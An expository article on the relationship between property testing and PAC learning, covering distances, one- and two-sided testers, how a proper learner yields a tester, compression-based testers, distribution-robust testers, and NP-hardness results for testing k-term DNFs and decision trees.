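# The relationship between property testing and learning

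## What testing and learning each ask about an unknown function

Property testing and learning are tasks in theoretical computer science in which an algorithm sees the value of an unknown function at a limited number of inputs. A learner must produce a good approximation of the function, while a tester must decide whether the function belongs to a given class or is far from every member of it. Testing requires only a yes-or-no answer, and for some classes it takes far less data than learning. For others it takes about as much, and under standard assumptions some classes are easier to learn than to test.

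*Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) illustrates the two tasks with a medical example. Each patient's record is a string x of n bits, one for each yes-or-no item in the file. The function f from {0,1}^n to {0,1} has f(x) = 1 if a patient with record x has a certain disease, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. With n = 50, there are about 10^15 possible records, more than the number of patients any hospital will ever treat. A doctor may want to know f, at least approximately, to predict the disease in new patients. She may also want to know whether f has a certain property, such as depending on at most k of the n items. A function with this property is called a k-junta.

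### Classes and distances

A class, or property, is a set of functions, and a function has the property if it belongs to the set. For example, the 1-juntas over {0,1}^3 are the functions from {0,1}^3 to {0,1} that depend on at most one bit of the input. Of the 256 functions from {0,1}^3 to {0,1}, eight are 1-juntas: the two constants, the three functions that copy one bit, and the three that negate one bit.

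The distance between two functions is the probability that they differ on a random input. Under the uniform distribution, the function "x1 and x2" differs from the function that copies x1 only where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which is a quarter of all inputs. No 1-junta comes closer, so "x1 and x2" is at distance 1/4 from the class. A function is ε-far from a class if it differs from every member with probability above ε. So "x1 and x2" is 0.1-far from the 1-juntas but not 0.3-far.

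The distance depends on the distribution as well as the functions. Suppose every patient who comes to the hospital has x2 = 1. Then "x1 and x2" agrees with x1 on every record, so its distance from the 1-juntas is zero.

### What a tester and a learner must deliver

A tester for a class of functions receives a distance parameter ε and some access to an unknown function f. It must, with high probability, accept if f belongs to the class and reject if f is ε-far from the class. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, let the user set the permitted error probability δ. Goldreich, in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, requires a correct answer with probability at least 2/3. The choice matters little because a majority vote over repeated runs quickly reduces the error.

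A tester may accept or reject a function that is neither in the class nor ε-far from it. For example, take ε = 0.1 and the function over {0,1}^n that copies x1 but flips the value when x2 to x6 are all 1. It depends on six variables, so it is not a 1-junta, but it differs from x1 on only one input in 32, so it is not far from the 1-juntas either. Ron, in *Algorithmic and Analysis Techniques in Property Testing*, explains that a user can conclude from an acceptance that f is probably close to the class, and from a rejection that f is probably not in it. An algorithm that reads f at every input before deciding also satisfies the definition, as Goldreich points out, so only testers that read much less are of interest.

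A learner works under a promise that f belongs to the class. It must output, with high probability, a hypothesis h within distance ε of f. This is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The hypothesis need not belong to the class, so if f copies x1 and ε = 0.1, a learner for 1-juntas may output the function with the flipped values described above. A proper learner's hypothesis must come from the class. Goldreich and colleagues let a proper learner halt without any output, but it may never output a function outside the class, even when the promise is false.

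A one-sided tester never rejects a member of the class, while a two-sided tester may do so with small probability. Suppose the class consists of the functions that depend on x1 alone. Two records with the same first bit and different values of f prove that f is not a member, and a one-sided tester rejects only when it finds such proof. Beretta and colleagues describe one-sided testers as deciding on proof and two-sided testers as deciding on evidence.

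A one-sided tester can need far more queries than a two-sided one. One example is testing whether a function on {0,1}^n is balanced, meaning that it takes the value 1 on exactly half of the inputs, under the uniform distribution with ε = 0.1. A two-sided tester can query 400 random inputs and accept if the share of ones is between 45 and 55 percent. By a standard bound on sampling error, it is wrong less than a third of the time, whatever n is. A one-sided tester cannot reject until it has found the same value on more than half of all 2^n inputs, because until then some balanced function is consistent with all the values it has read.

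### Queries, random examples and unknown distributions

An algorithm can get information about f through queries or random examples. In a query, the algorithm chooses an input and receives the value of f on it. A random example is an input drawn from the distribution, together with its value. Queries make sense when f is a computer program that can be run on any input, or a graph in which one can look up whether two vertices share an edge. They don't make sense in a hospital because, as Beretta and colleagues note, nobody can make up a patient and see whether that patient has the disease. An algorithm that uses only random examples is called sample-based.

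An algorithm that can make queries needs only two to check whether the first bit matters at a record x. It compares f at x with f at x with its first bit flipped. Random examples almost never contain such a pair. With n = 50 and a million examples from the uniform distribution, the chance that any two differ in the first bit alone is below one in two thousand. A sample-based algorithm therefore has to get information about the first bit less directly.

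The other assumption concerns the distribution, which the algorithm knows in some settings, most often because it is uniform. A distribution-free algorithm must work for every distribution without being told which one it is. This is more manageable because distance is measured under the same distribution that supplies the examples. If the distribution never produces a patient with x2 = 0, errors on such patients do not count.

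### VC dimension and the price of learning

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class determines, up to a small factor, how much data is necessary for distribution-free learning. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class realises every possible labelling. For example, the eight 1-juntas over {0,1}^3 have VC dimension 3. On the inputs 000, 011 and 101, copying the first bit gives the labels 0, 0, 1, copying the second gives 0, 1, 0, and copying the third gives 0, 1, 1. The three negated copies give the opposite labellings, and the two constants give the remaining two, so the class realises all eight labellings. Four inputs have sixteen labellings, which is more than eight functions can realise. Over {0,1}^50, the class of 1-juntas has 102 functions and VC dimension 6, while the class of all functions has VC dimension 2^50.

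Learning a class with a large VC dimension takes many examples because the values of f on part of a shattered set do not restrict its values on the rest. Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2024), in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms*, state that the number of examples needed for proper learning is between the order of VC/ε and the order of (VC/ε)·log(1/ε), where VC is the VC dimension, and that each bound is tight for some classes. Queries do not help a distribution-free learner much. Fei (2026), in *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions*, cites a 1993 result by György Turán that for constant ε such a learner still needs a number of values proportional to the VC dimension.

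### Two differences that pull in opposite directions

One of the two differences Goldreich and colleagues named between the tasks is that a tester need not output a description of f, which makes its task easier. A learner for 10-juntas must produce a rule that predicts f on new records, which in the worst case means filling in most of a table with 2^10 = 1,024 rows. The tester outputs only a single bit, but that does not guarantee that it needs little data. For many classes, the hard mathematical work is finding out whether little data is enough.

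On the other hand, a tester gets no promise that f is in the class, which makes its task harder. If the disease depends on thirty items, a learner for 10-juntas may output anything, because its guarantee covers only 10-juntas. A tester must still reject the function if it is ε-far from every 10-junta.

Two extreme classes show that either task can require more data than the other. If the class contains every function from {0,1}^n to {0,1}, a tester can accept without looking at any data, while a distribution-free learner needs on the order of 2^n examples. Now suppose the class contains only the constant function 0. The learner is promised that f is in the class, so it can output 0 without looking at any data. The tester has no such promise and needs examples. If f is ε-far from 0, each random example has the value 1 with probability above ε, so the probability that 2/ε examples all have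 the value 0 is below e^(-2), or about 14 percent. With fewer than some constant times 1/ε examples, the tester could not tell the two cases apart. Distribution-free testing never takes more than a constant factor more examples than learning, apart from cases like this one. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, treat classes with a single member as pathological exceptions. The missing promise can, however, greatly increase the tester's running time.

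### Where the question came from

Property testing was studied before it was compared with learning. According to Ron, it was implicit in Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test for linear functions, and Rubinfeld and Sudan first defined it explicitly in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). They were working on program checking, the problem of determining whether a program computes what it should, and the property they tested was being a low-degree polynomial. Their tester could query the program on any input it chose, and they measured distance under the uniform distribution.

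Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron presented their paper at a conference in 1996 and published the journal version in 1998. They applied testing to graphs and other combinatorial objects. They also changed the definition of testing to allow an arbitrary distribution over the inputs and testers that see only random examples. Both changes came from Valiant's model of learning. A tester and a learner could now work from the same data under the same measure of distance, so researchers could compare how much data each needs.

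The analysis of a learning algorithm usually starts from the assumption that f belongs to some class, and if the assumption is wrong, the effort of learning may be wasted. Goldreich and colleagues therefore suggested testing the assumption first. In *Property Testing*, Ron (2008) makes this the main link between the two fields, with a tester run first to select the hypothesis class for a learner to use. Statisticians call this kind of choice model selection.

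The hospital might be choosing between 10-juntas and 20-juntas. According to Beretta and colleagues, learning a k-junta takes on the order of (2^k + log C(n,k))/ε examples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The term 2^k is about a thousand for k = 10 and about a million for k = 20, so the hospital would like to know whether ten items are enough before it collects data for twenty. Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2023), in *Distribution Testing Under the Parity Trace*, regard the distribution-free sample-based model as essential for this use. The hospital, for example, does not choose its patients or know the distribution they come from.

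Testing a class before learning with it can rule out a useful class, because real data rarely fit a class exactly and an ordinary tester may reject a function that the class approximates well, such as one at distance 0.01 from the 10-juntas. Goldreich and colleagues already listed a variant that fixes this, which later authors call tolerant testing. It takes two distance parameters and must accept every function within the smaller one. This guarantee is stronger, but it can require far more resources. With either kind of tester, testing first is worthwhile only if it uses far fewer resources than the learning it is meant to save. Otherwise, one could just run a proper learner and check its hypothesis against fresh data.

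For a class H, let m_learn(H, ε) be the smallest number of random examples with which a distribution-free learner can reach accuracy ε, and let m_test(H, ε) be the corresponding number for a tester with distance parameter ε. The VC dimension determines the first number up to the factor log(1/ε). Nobody has found a comparable formula for the second, and Fei still lists the comparison among the open problems in 2026. Where queries are available, write q_learn and q_test for the numbers of values that the two algorithms need. With ≪ for "much smaller than", the question is then:

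For which classes H is m_test(H, ε) ≪ m_learn(H, ε), and for which is q_test(H, ε) ≪ q_learn(H, ε)?

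## How a proper learner becomes a tester

Anyone who has a proper learner for a class can also test the class, by running the learner and checking its hypothesis on new examples. Goldreich and colleagues proved this as Proposition 3.1.1 of their 1998 paper. Let m(n, ε, δ) be the number of random examples that a proper learner needs to reach accuracy ε on functions of n bits, with error probability δ. The class then has a tester that uses

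m(n, ε/2, δ/2) + O(log(1/δ)/ε)

random examples, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The same relation holds between the running times.

### The algorithm and its proof

The tester for distance ε and error probability δ takes three steps:

1. Run the learner with accuracy ε/2 and error probability δ/2. If it halts without a hypothesis, reject.
2. Otherwise, take its hypothesis h, draw O(log(1/δ)/ε) fresh random examples, and count how often h differs from f on them.
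3. Accept if the share of differences is below 3ε/4, and reject if it is not.

If f is in the class, the learner outputs a hypothesis within ε/2 of f with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The expected share of differences is then at most ε/2, and the observed share stays below 3ε/4 with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The tester therefore accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now suppose f is ε-far from the class. If the learner outputs nothing, the tester correctly rejects. If the learner outputs h, then h belongs to the class, so it differs from f with probability above ε, whichever member it is. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the observed share of disagreements is at least 3ε/4 and the tester rejects.

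The number of fresh examples comes from the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. Goldreich and colleagues cite the additive form here, but it would require on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples. The multiplicative form, also in their appendix, gives the number in the proposition. With s fresh examples, a hypothesis at distance ε or more is wrong on less than a 3ε/4 fraction of them with probability at most e^(−εs/32), and a hypothesis within ε/2 is wrong on at least a 3ε/4 fraction with probability at most e^(−εs/24). So s = (32/ε)·ln(2/δ) is enough for both cases.

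Only the argument for far functions uses the fact that the learner is proper. Let f be the function "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1" and let the class be the conjunctions, which are functions such as "x1 and not x2" that require certain bits to have certain values. Under the uniform distribution, f is at distance 1/4 from the class. An improper learner for conjunctions might still output f itself, which would pass the check on every fresh example, so the tester would accept a function that it should reject. This problem can't always be avoided, since some classes are easy to learn improperly but hard to test. Goldreich and colleagues remark that it is usually easy to ensure that a learner is proper when the form of a hypothesis shows whether it belongs to the class. One can then discard any hypothesis of the wrong form.

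The check needs fresh examples because the learner chose h to fit the old ones. Let f be a random function on 50-bit records, and suppose a learner for 1-juntas sees only five examples. With probability about 96 percent, some bit or its negation matches all five labels, although every 1-junta differs from f on about half of all inputs. The same 1-junta has only a 1/32 chance of matching all five labels on fresh examples. A real learner would use more examples, but the Chernoff bound applies only to a hypothesis that does not depend on the examples used to check it.

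### Conjunctions over 100 variables

One example is the class of conjunctions over n = 100 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/3. Each variable can appear unnegated, negated, or not at all, which gives 3^100 functions. The constant function 0 is also a conjunction, because "x1 and not x1" is never true.

A simple proper learner starts with all 200 literals (the 100 variables and their negations). For every example with the value 1, it deletes the literals that are false on that example. It then outputs the conjunction of the remaining literals. If f is a conjunction, its own literals are never deleted, so the output has the value 0 wherever f does. The output also has the value 1 on every example where f does, so it agrees with the whole sample.

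The learner must reach accuracy 0.05 with error probability 1/6. A conjunction at distance more than 0.05 from f agrees with m random examples with probability at most e^(−0.05m). Adding up this probability over all conjunctions gives at most 3^100·e^(−0.05m), ignoring the one extra function. This is at most 1/6 when

m ≥ (100·ln 3 + ln 6)/0.05 ≈ 2,233.1,

so 2,234 examples are enough. The check takes (32/0.1)·ln 6 ≈ 573.4 examples, or 574 in whole numbers. With the additive Chernoff bound it would take 1,434. The tester uses 2,808 examples in total, and accepts if h is wrong on at most 43 of the 574 fresh ones.

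If f is the function "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1" and the distribution is uniform, the learner soon deletes every literal and outputs the empty conjunction, which is 1 everywhere. This hypothesis is wrong on about 287 of the fresh examples, so the tester rejects.

With 1,000 variables, the learning step would take about 22,000 examples, while the check would still take 574. The number of examples needed to check a given hypothesis doesn't depend on the size of the class, and the tester uses nearly all its examples to find a hypothesis to check.

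### Consequences for testing and for learning

Write m_proper(H, ε) for the number of random examples that a distribution-free proper learner for H needs, with a constant error probability. The proposition then gives

m_test(H, ε) ≤ m_proper(H, ε/2) + O(1/ε).

If the VC dimension of a class grows polynomially with n, a proper learner needs only polynomially many examples, and so does a tester. The running time may still be exponential, because the learner must find a member of the class that agrees with the sample, and for many classes the only known way is to search through an enormous number of candidates. The deletion procedure for conjunctions is fast because it doesn't need this search.

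The inequality is tight for some classes, such as linear functions, which add up a fixed subset of the input bits modulo 2. Alon, Hod and Weinstein (2018) found in *On Active and Passive Testing* that under the uniform distribution, with ε constant, testing linear functions from random examples and learning them properly both take n examples plus a constant. With somewhat fewer than n examples, the inputs are usually linearly independent, so any labels fit some linear function, and a tester cannot distinguish a linear function from random labels. For symmetric functions, whose value depends only on the number of ones in the input, testing takes fewer examples than proper learning, on the order of n^(1/4) compared with √n.

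The proposition also turns lower bounds for testing into lower bounds for proper learning. If every tester with distance parameter ε needs M examples, then every proper learner needs at least M − O(1/ε) examples to reach accuracy ε/2. If no fast algorithm can test a class, then no fast algorithm can properly learn it either. Goldreich and colleagues thought that many known hardness results for proper learning were more naturally results about testing, which then imply that proper learning is hard.

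Goldreich and colleagues also considered agnostic learning, in which the learner, like a tester, gets no promise about f. It must output a hypothesis h from the class that is almost as close to f as any member is. An agnostic learner is also a proper learner, so the proposition already applies to it, and they could get nothing more from its resemblance to a tester. An agnostic learner does help with tolerant testing, where the tester must also accept functions close to the class. The distance between h and f is nearly the distance from f to the class, and the tester can estimate it from fresh examples.

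The proposition also holds for a known distribution and for algorithms that make queries. With queries, the tester can sometimes avoid the learner's dependence on n. *Almost Optimal Proper Learning and Testing Polynomials* (Bshouty, 2022) uses such a reduction for s-sparse polynomials, which are sums modulo 2 of at most s products of variables. A learner that makes q(s, n) queries yields a tester that makes q(s, Õ(s)) + Õ(s/ε) queries, where Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The tester only has to learn a polynomial over about s variables, even if f has millions.

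*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) has a similar theorem for classes of k-juntas that stay the same when one renames variables or fixes some of them to 0 or 1. If Q(n) queries are enough to learn such a class exactly and properly, then

Q(O(k²)) + O(k·log²k/log log k + 1/ε)

queries are enough to test it. The theorem extends to exact learners that are not proper, but the tester's running time then becomes exponential in k.

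### A one-sided tester from sample compression

The tester in the proposition has two-sided error. It can reject a member of the class because the learner failed or the fresh examples were unrepresentative. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler tester that draws random examples and accepts exactly when some member of the class agrees with all of them. This tester has one-sided error, and the paper describes it as the only tester with one-sided error when queries are unavailable.

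For the conjunctions above, the consistency tester needs fewer examples than the tester built from the learner. If f is 0.1-far from the class, the probability that some conjunction agrees with all m examples is at most 3^100·e^(−0.1m), which is below 1/3 for m = 1,110. The consistency tester needs fewer examples because it only has to rule out conjunctions at distance 0.1, while the learner had to rule out those at distance 0.05, and because it has no separate check.

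This calculation does not work for infinite classes. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms had already shown that O((VC/ε)·log(1/ε)) examples are enough for the consistency tester. Chen and colleagues remove the log(1/ε) factor for some classes using sample compression. A compression scheme of size ℓ takes any sample labelled by a member of the class, keeps at most ℓ of its examples, and uses these alone to reconstruct a function that agrees with the entire sample.

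*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the example of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, where a point has the value 1 if it lies inside the rectangle. The scheme keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest sample points with the value 1, and its hypothesis is the smallest such rectangle that contains them. This rectangle contains every sample point with the value 1, and it contains none with the value 0 because it lies inside the true rectangle. The scheme has size 4, however large the sample is.

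A compression scheme gives a learner because its hypothesis depends on only a few examples, so the rest can serve as fresh examples for checking it. Since the kept examples depend on the sample, the proof must allow for every possible choice of them, which usually adds a logarithmic factor to the number of examples needed. Chen and colleagues use a 2020 result of Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy that removes this factor for stable schemes, where deleting examples that were not kept never changes which ones are kept. The rectangle scheme is stable because the leftmost point stays leftmost when other points are deleted. If a class has a stable scheme that reconstructs members of the class, O((ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough for proper learning.

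Moving from learning to one-sided testing requires a second quantity, the size of a minimal certificate. A certificate for a function f outside the class is a set of inputs such that every function in the class disagrees with f on at least one of them. It is minimal if removing any input leaves a set that is no longer a certificate. For rectangles, a finite minimal certificate has at most five points: one where f is 0, and up to four where f is 1 whose bounding rectangle contains the first point.

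Let c be the largest size of a finite minimal certificate for any function outside the class. Chen and colleagues prove that the consistency tester needs only

O((ℓ + c + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples. The proof fixes a function f that is ε-far from the class H and adds it to H as one more member. The enlarged class has a stable scheme of size at most max(ℓ, c). If some member of H agrees with the sample, the scheme works as before. If none does, the scheme keeps a minimal certificate, choosing between several by a fixed order, and reconstructs f.

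This scheme gives a proper learner for the enlarged class, so when f labels the examples, the learner's output is probably within ε of f. Every member of H is more than ε from f, so that output must be f itself. But the scheme reconstructs f only if the sample contains a certificate, and then the consistency tester rejects. The learner appears only in the proof, so the tester needs neither a description of f nor a compression step.

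For rectangles, ℓ + c is at most 9, so the number of examples is O(log(1/δ)/ε). For halfspaces the theorem gives O((n + log(1/δ))/ε).

### Testers that can abstain

A learner that assumes a particular distribution can need far fewer examples than a distribution-free one. Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction with five or more literals equals 1 on at most one input in 32, so the constant 0 is within 0.05 of it. A learner for the 100-variable example then needs to consider only the constant 0 and the roughly 64 million conjunctions with at most four literals. About 400 examples are enough, compared with 2,234 before. However, the user may be unable to confirm that the distribution is uniform, because testing uniformity over {0,1}^n takes a number of samples exponential in n.

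*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) observes that part of the tester's guarantee still holds when the assumption about the distribution D is wrong. If f is ε-far from the class under D, every hypothesis in the class differs from f with probability above ε under D. The tester can detect this with fresh examples from D, whether or not the learner succeeded. But when the assumption is wrong, the tester may reject a member of the class. The paper calls such a tester distribution-picky: it must reject functions that are ε-far under D, whatever D is, but it has to accept members only when the assumption about D holds.

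For example, let f be the conjunction "x1 to x10 are all 1". Suppose that half of the records have 1s in all ten of these positions, while each of the others has a single 0 among them, in a random position. The remaining 90 bits are random. Neither the constant 0 nor any conjunction with at most four literals agrees with f on more than 70 percent of such records. The learner that assumes the uniform distribution therefore cannot output a good hypothesis, and the picky tester will probably reject f even though f is a conjunction.

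To deal with such cases, Chen and colleagues define distribution-robust testers, which can accept, reject or abstain. With high probability, a distribution-robust tester must meet three conditions:

- It does not reject a member of the class, whatever D is.
- It does not accept a function that is ε-far from the class under D, whatever D is.
- It does not abstain when the assumption about D holds.

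If the assumed distribution is a single known distribution D*, queries can be used to turn a picky tester into a robust one. The robust tester runs the picky tester a constant number of times on examples from D and records the acceptance rate. It then does the same with inputs it draws from D*, querying f for their values. If the two acceptance rates differ by more than 0.01, the robust tester abstains. Otherwise it gives the majority answer from the runs on D.

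Suppose the picky tester errs with probability at most 1/4. If f is in the class, the runs on D* mostly accept, so the robust tester abstains when the runs on D mostly reject, because the two acceptance rates differ. If f is ε-far under D, the runs on D mostly reject, so the robust tester cannot accept. If D = D*, both sets of runs have the same acceptance probability, and with enough runs their acceptance rates are unlikely to differ by more than 0.01. For the conjunction of ten bits, the runs on uniform inputs accept because f is almost always 0 there. The runs on D reject, so the robust tester abstains.

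The construction needs queries, so the hospital could not use it. Where queries are available, it can greatly reduce the number needed. For conjunctions, Chen and colleagues obtain a robust tester that uses O(log n·log(1/ε)/ε) queries, while distribution-free testing requires roughly n^(1/3). They also reduce the number to Õ(1/ε), independent of n, by replacing the learner with a procedure that only simulates a function close to f.

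The method also applies to monotone functions, whose value never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. A known proper learner for the uniform distribution gives a robust tester with n^(O(√n/ε)) queries and examples, while distribution-free testing requires 2^(Ω(n)), where Ω(n) means at least a constant times n. For constant ε, the exponent falls from order n to order √n·log n, but the tester still needs far too many queries when n is large.

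The assumption can also cover a family of distributions. For functions of n real numbers, for example, a user may want to assume only that the coordinates are independent. The tester can then draw n inputs from D and combine the first coordinate of the first input, the second coordinate of the second, and so on. The resulting input has independent coordinates, each with the same distribution as in D. If the coordinates were already independent, this procedure reproduces D, so the tester can use it instead of drawing from D*. For monotone functions, this gives a robust tester that uses 2^(Õ(√n/ε)) queries and examples.

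A tester that assumes the distribution is uniform needs only about √n queries to test whether a function is monotone. Chen and colleagues prove that a robust tester needs at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) queries or examples if it chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. Such testers therefore need exponentially more queries or examples to abstain when the distribution is wrong than to assume that it is right. It is an open question whether a robust tester that adapts its queries to earlier answers could need only polynomially many.

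## Classes that are easy to learn and hard to test

The tester built from a learner relies on the learner's hypothesis belonging to the class and on a few fresh examples being enough to compare the hypothesis with f. Testing may take far more computing time than learning if the hypothesis can lie outside the class, and far more data if the comparison needs many examples.

### Two ways to write the same function

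The k-term DNF formulas are the standard example of a class that is easy to learn only improperly. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each an AND of literals, and a k-term DNF has at most k terms. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each an OR of literals. A k-CNF can have any number of clauses, each with at most k literals.

Every k-term DNF is equivalent to a k-CNF. To find it, pick one literal from each term in every possible way, and turn each choice into a clause. For a formula with two terms, this gives

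(x1 and x3) or (x2 and x4) = (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x4) and (x3 or x2) and (x3 or x4).

A learner for k-term DNF can therefore look for a k-CNF, as Pitt and Valiant (1988) point out in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*. It can use the deletion procedure for conjunctions, with all clauses of at most k literals instead of single literals. With 100 variables and k = 2, the procedure starts with 20,000 clauses, and for fixed k the number grows only polynomially with n. But the output is usually not equivalent to any k-term DNF, so the learner is improper.

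### From a tester to an NP-hard problem

Goldreich and colleagues showed in Proposition 3.2.1 that some classes can be learned in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, but cannot be tested within such a time bound unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

The proof concerns the consistency problem for a class. The input is a list of t points x_1, ..., x_t with labels s_1, ..., s_t, and the question is whether some member of the class has the value s_i at x_i for every i. A fast distribution-free, sample-based tester would solve this problem as follows:

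1. Set ε = 1/(2t) and the error probability to 1/3.
2. Whenever the tester requests a random example, pick an index i uniformly from 1 to t and supply x_i with the label s_i.
3. Answer "yes" if the tester accepts and "no" if it rejects.

If some member of the class fits the list, the tester receives random examples labeled by that member, so it accepts with probability at least 2/3. If no member fits, let f be the function that has the listed labels on the t points and is 0 elsewhere. Every member differs from f on at least one listed point, and each listed point has probability at least 1/t, so f is ε-far from the class and the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3. Since 1/ε = 2t, the procedure takes polynomial time.

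Pitt and Valiant had already proved that the consistency problem for k-term DNF is NP-hard for every k ≥ 2. For k ≥ 3, a reduction from graph colouring shows this. Graph colouring is the problem of giving each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The reduction uses one variable per vertex. Each vertex gives a point labelled 1, which has a 0 at that vertex and 1s elsewhere. Each edge gives a point labelled 0, which has 0s at its two ends and 1s elsewhere.

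A k-colouring gives a k-term DNF that fits these points. Each colour's term is the AND of all variables whose vertices do not have that colour. This term is true on the point of every vertex with that colour, and false on an edge's point unless both ends of the edge have that colour.

Conversely, suppose a k-term DNF fits the points, and colour each vertex by a term that is true on its point. If adjacent vertices i and j had the same term, that term would be true when only x_i is 0 and when only x_j is 0. It could then contain neither variable, negated or not, so it would also be true on the edge's point, where both are 0. That point has the label 0, so adjacent vertices must get different colours.

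The square with vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 and edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 can be coloured with 1 and 3 red and 2 and 4 blue. This colouring gives the two-term formula above, whose CNF has exactly one clause per edge. Adding the edge 1–3 makes vertices 1, 2 and 3 a triangle, so two colours are no longer enough, and no 2-term DNF fits the nine labelled points. Adding the clause "x1 or x3" to the CNF still gives a 2-CNF that fits them all. The same construction works for every graph, so the learner always finds a k-CNF that agrees with the list, whether or not the graph has a k-colouring. The learner's success is therefore no evidence that f is a k-term DNF.

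(Two-colouring a graph is easy. For k = 2, Pitt and Valiant used a harder version of the problem, in which larger sets of vertices must not all have the same colour.)

The class of k-CNFs is easy to test, because the deletion procedure is a proper learner for it. So a class that is easy to test can contain one that is hard to test, in this case the class of k-term DNFs. A learner for a class also learns every subclass, but a tester for k-CNF does not also test k-term DNF, because it must accept k-CNFs that are far from every k-term DNF, and a tester for k-term DNF must reject them.

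Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, distinguishes hardness results for learners whose hypotheses must have a particular form from results that apply to any hypothesis. Results of the first kind, such as the one for k-term DNF, need only assumptions like P ≠ NP, while those of the second kind rest on stronger, often cryptographic, assumptions. A tester must decide whether f is close to a function of the required form, even when a learner may output a hypothesis of a different form (improper learning). The decision task corresponding to improper learning is refutation, which is distinguishing examples labelled by a member of the class from examples with random labels.

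According to *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019), it is NP-hard to learn 2-term DNFs with t-term DNFs as hypotheses, for any constant t, even if the hypothesis only has to be slightly better than guessing.

### Hardness with queries and a constant distance

The proof of Proposition 3.2.1 fails for testers that make queries, because such a tester could query f at a point that is not on the list. Answering correctly would require knowing a formula that fits the list, which is what the procedure is meant to determine. The proof also requires ε to shrink as the list grows.

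*Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) overcame both limitations for decision trees. A decision tree computes f(x) by reading one bit of x at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Each input to the basic function marks a subset of the vertices, and the function's value is 1 if that subset is exactly the two ends of an edge. Anyone who has the graph can answer queries about this function without knowing a vertex cover.

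The size of the smallest decision tree for the function depends on the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover. If a graph with n vertices and m edges has a cover of size c, there is a tree of size at most c + m + mn. If every cover has at least c' vertices, every tree has size at least c' + m. The mn term can be larger than the difference between c and c', so Koch and colleagues enlarged the function in a way that multiplies the other terms but not mn. They also constructed a distribution under which even approximating the function requires a large tree when the graph has no small cover.

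Their theorem rules out polynomial-time distribution-free testers for decision trees of size proportional to n, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems in polynomial time. This holds for some constant ε, even if the tester can query f. In 1993, Nader Bshouty had given a polynomial-time improper learner for decision trees that uses the same access to f and outputs formulas of depth 3 rather than decision trees.

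### Enough data but not enough time

None of these results implies that a tester needs many examples. Over 100 variables there are at most 3^300 three-term DNFs. By the calculation used earlier for conjunctions, a tester with ε = 0.1 that accepts when some three-term DNF agrees with the whole sample needs only

m ≥ (300·ln 3 + ln 3)/0.1 ≈ 3,306.8,

or 3,307 examples. What it lacks is a fast way to find out whether such a formula exists.

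Without a limit on computing time, requiring a learner to be proper hardly changes how many examples it needs. For constant ε, an improper distribution-free learner also needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, so it can save at most a constant factor. Testing therefore never takes much more data than learning, except for the degenerate classes that Blais and colleagues set aside. When the distribution is known, one can convert an improper hypothesis into a proper one directly. If h is within ε/4 of f, then at least one member of the class is within ε/4 of h, namely f itself. Any member that close to h is within ε/2 of f and can replace h. Finding one takes no new examples but may take exponential time.

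The gap between the data and the time needed for these classes depends on unproved assumptions. Pitt and Valiant observe that if P = NP, then for every class whose members are easy to evaluate, a learner could quickly find a member that agrees with its sample. This learner would be proper, so it would also give a fast tester. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) sharpens the result for learning, showing that if randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every NP problem, then almost all commonly studied classes are learnable in polynomial time with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

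*Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2025) constructs properties with almost any desired gap between queries and time, without such an assumption. Let N be the number of values in the complete table of f, and let q(N) and t(N) be suitable functions, with t somewhat larger than q. Then some property can be tested with O(q(N)) queries, but every tester for it needs Ω(q(N)/log q(N)) queries and Ω(t(N)) time. For example, a property may need only about √N queries even though every tester takes at least on the order of N^10 steps. The distance parameter ε is constant, so the hardness does not come from making ε tiny.

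The construction puts two strings side by side. The first has a property that is easy to decide but requires a tester to read much of the string. The second encodes an instance of a hard decision problem with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different instances differ in a constant fraction of their positions. The encoding of a "no" instance is therefore far from the encoding of every "yes" instance, and a tester has to solve the problem to tell them apart. Repeating short strings many times keeps the number of queries low.

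The unconditional theorem leaves the true running time uncertain, because the known tester may take time exponential in t(N). Assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues narrow this range to t(N)^(1+γ), up to logarithmic factors, for any constant γ > 0. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment.

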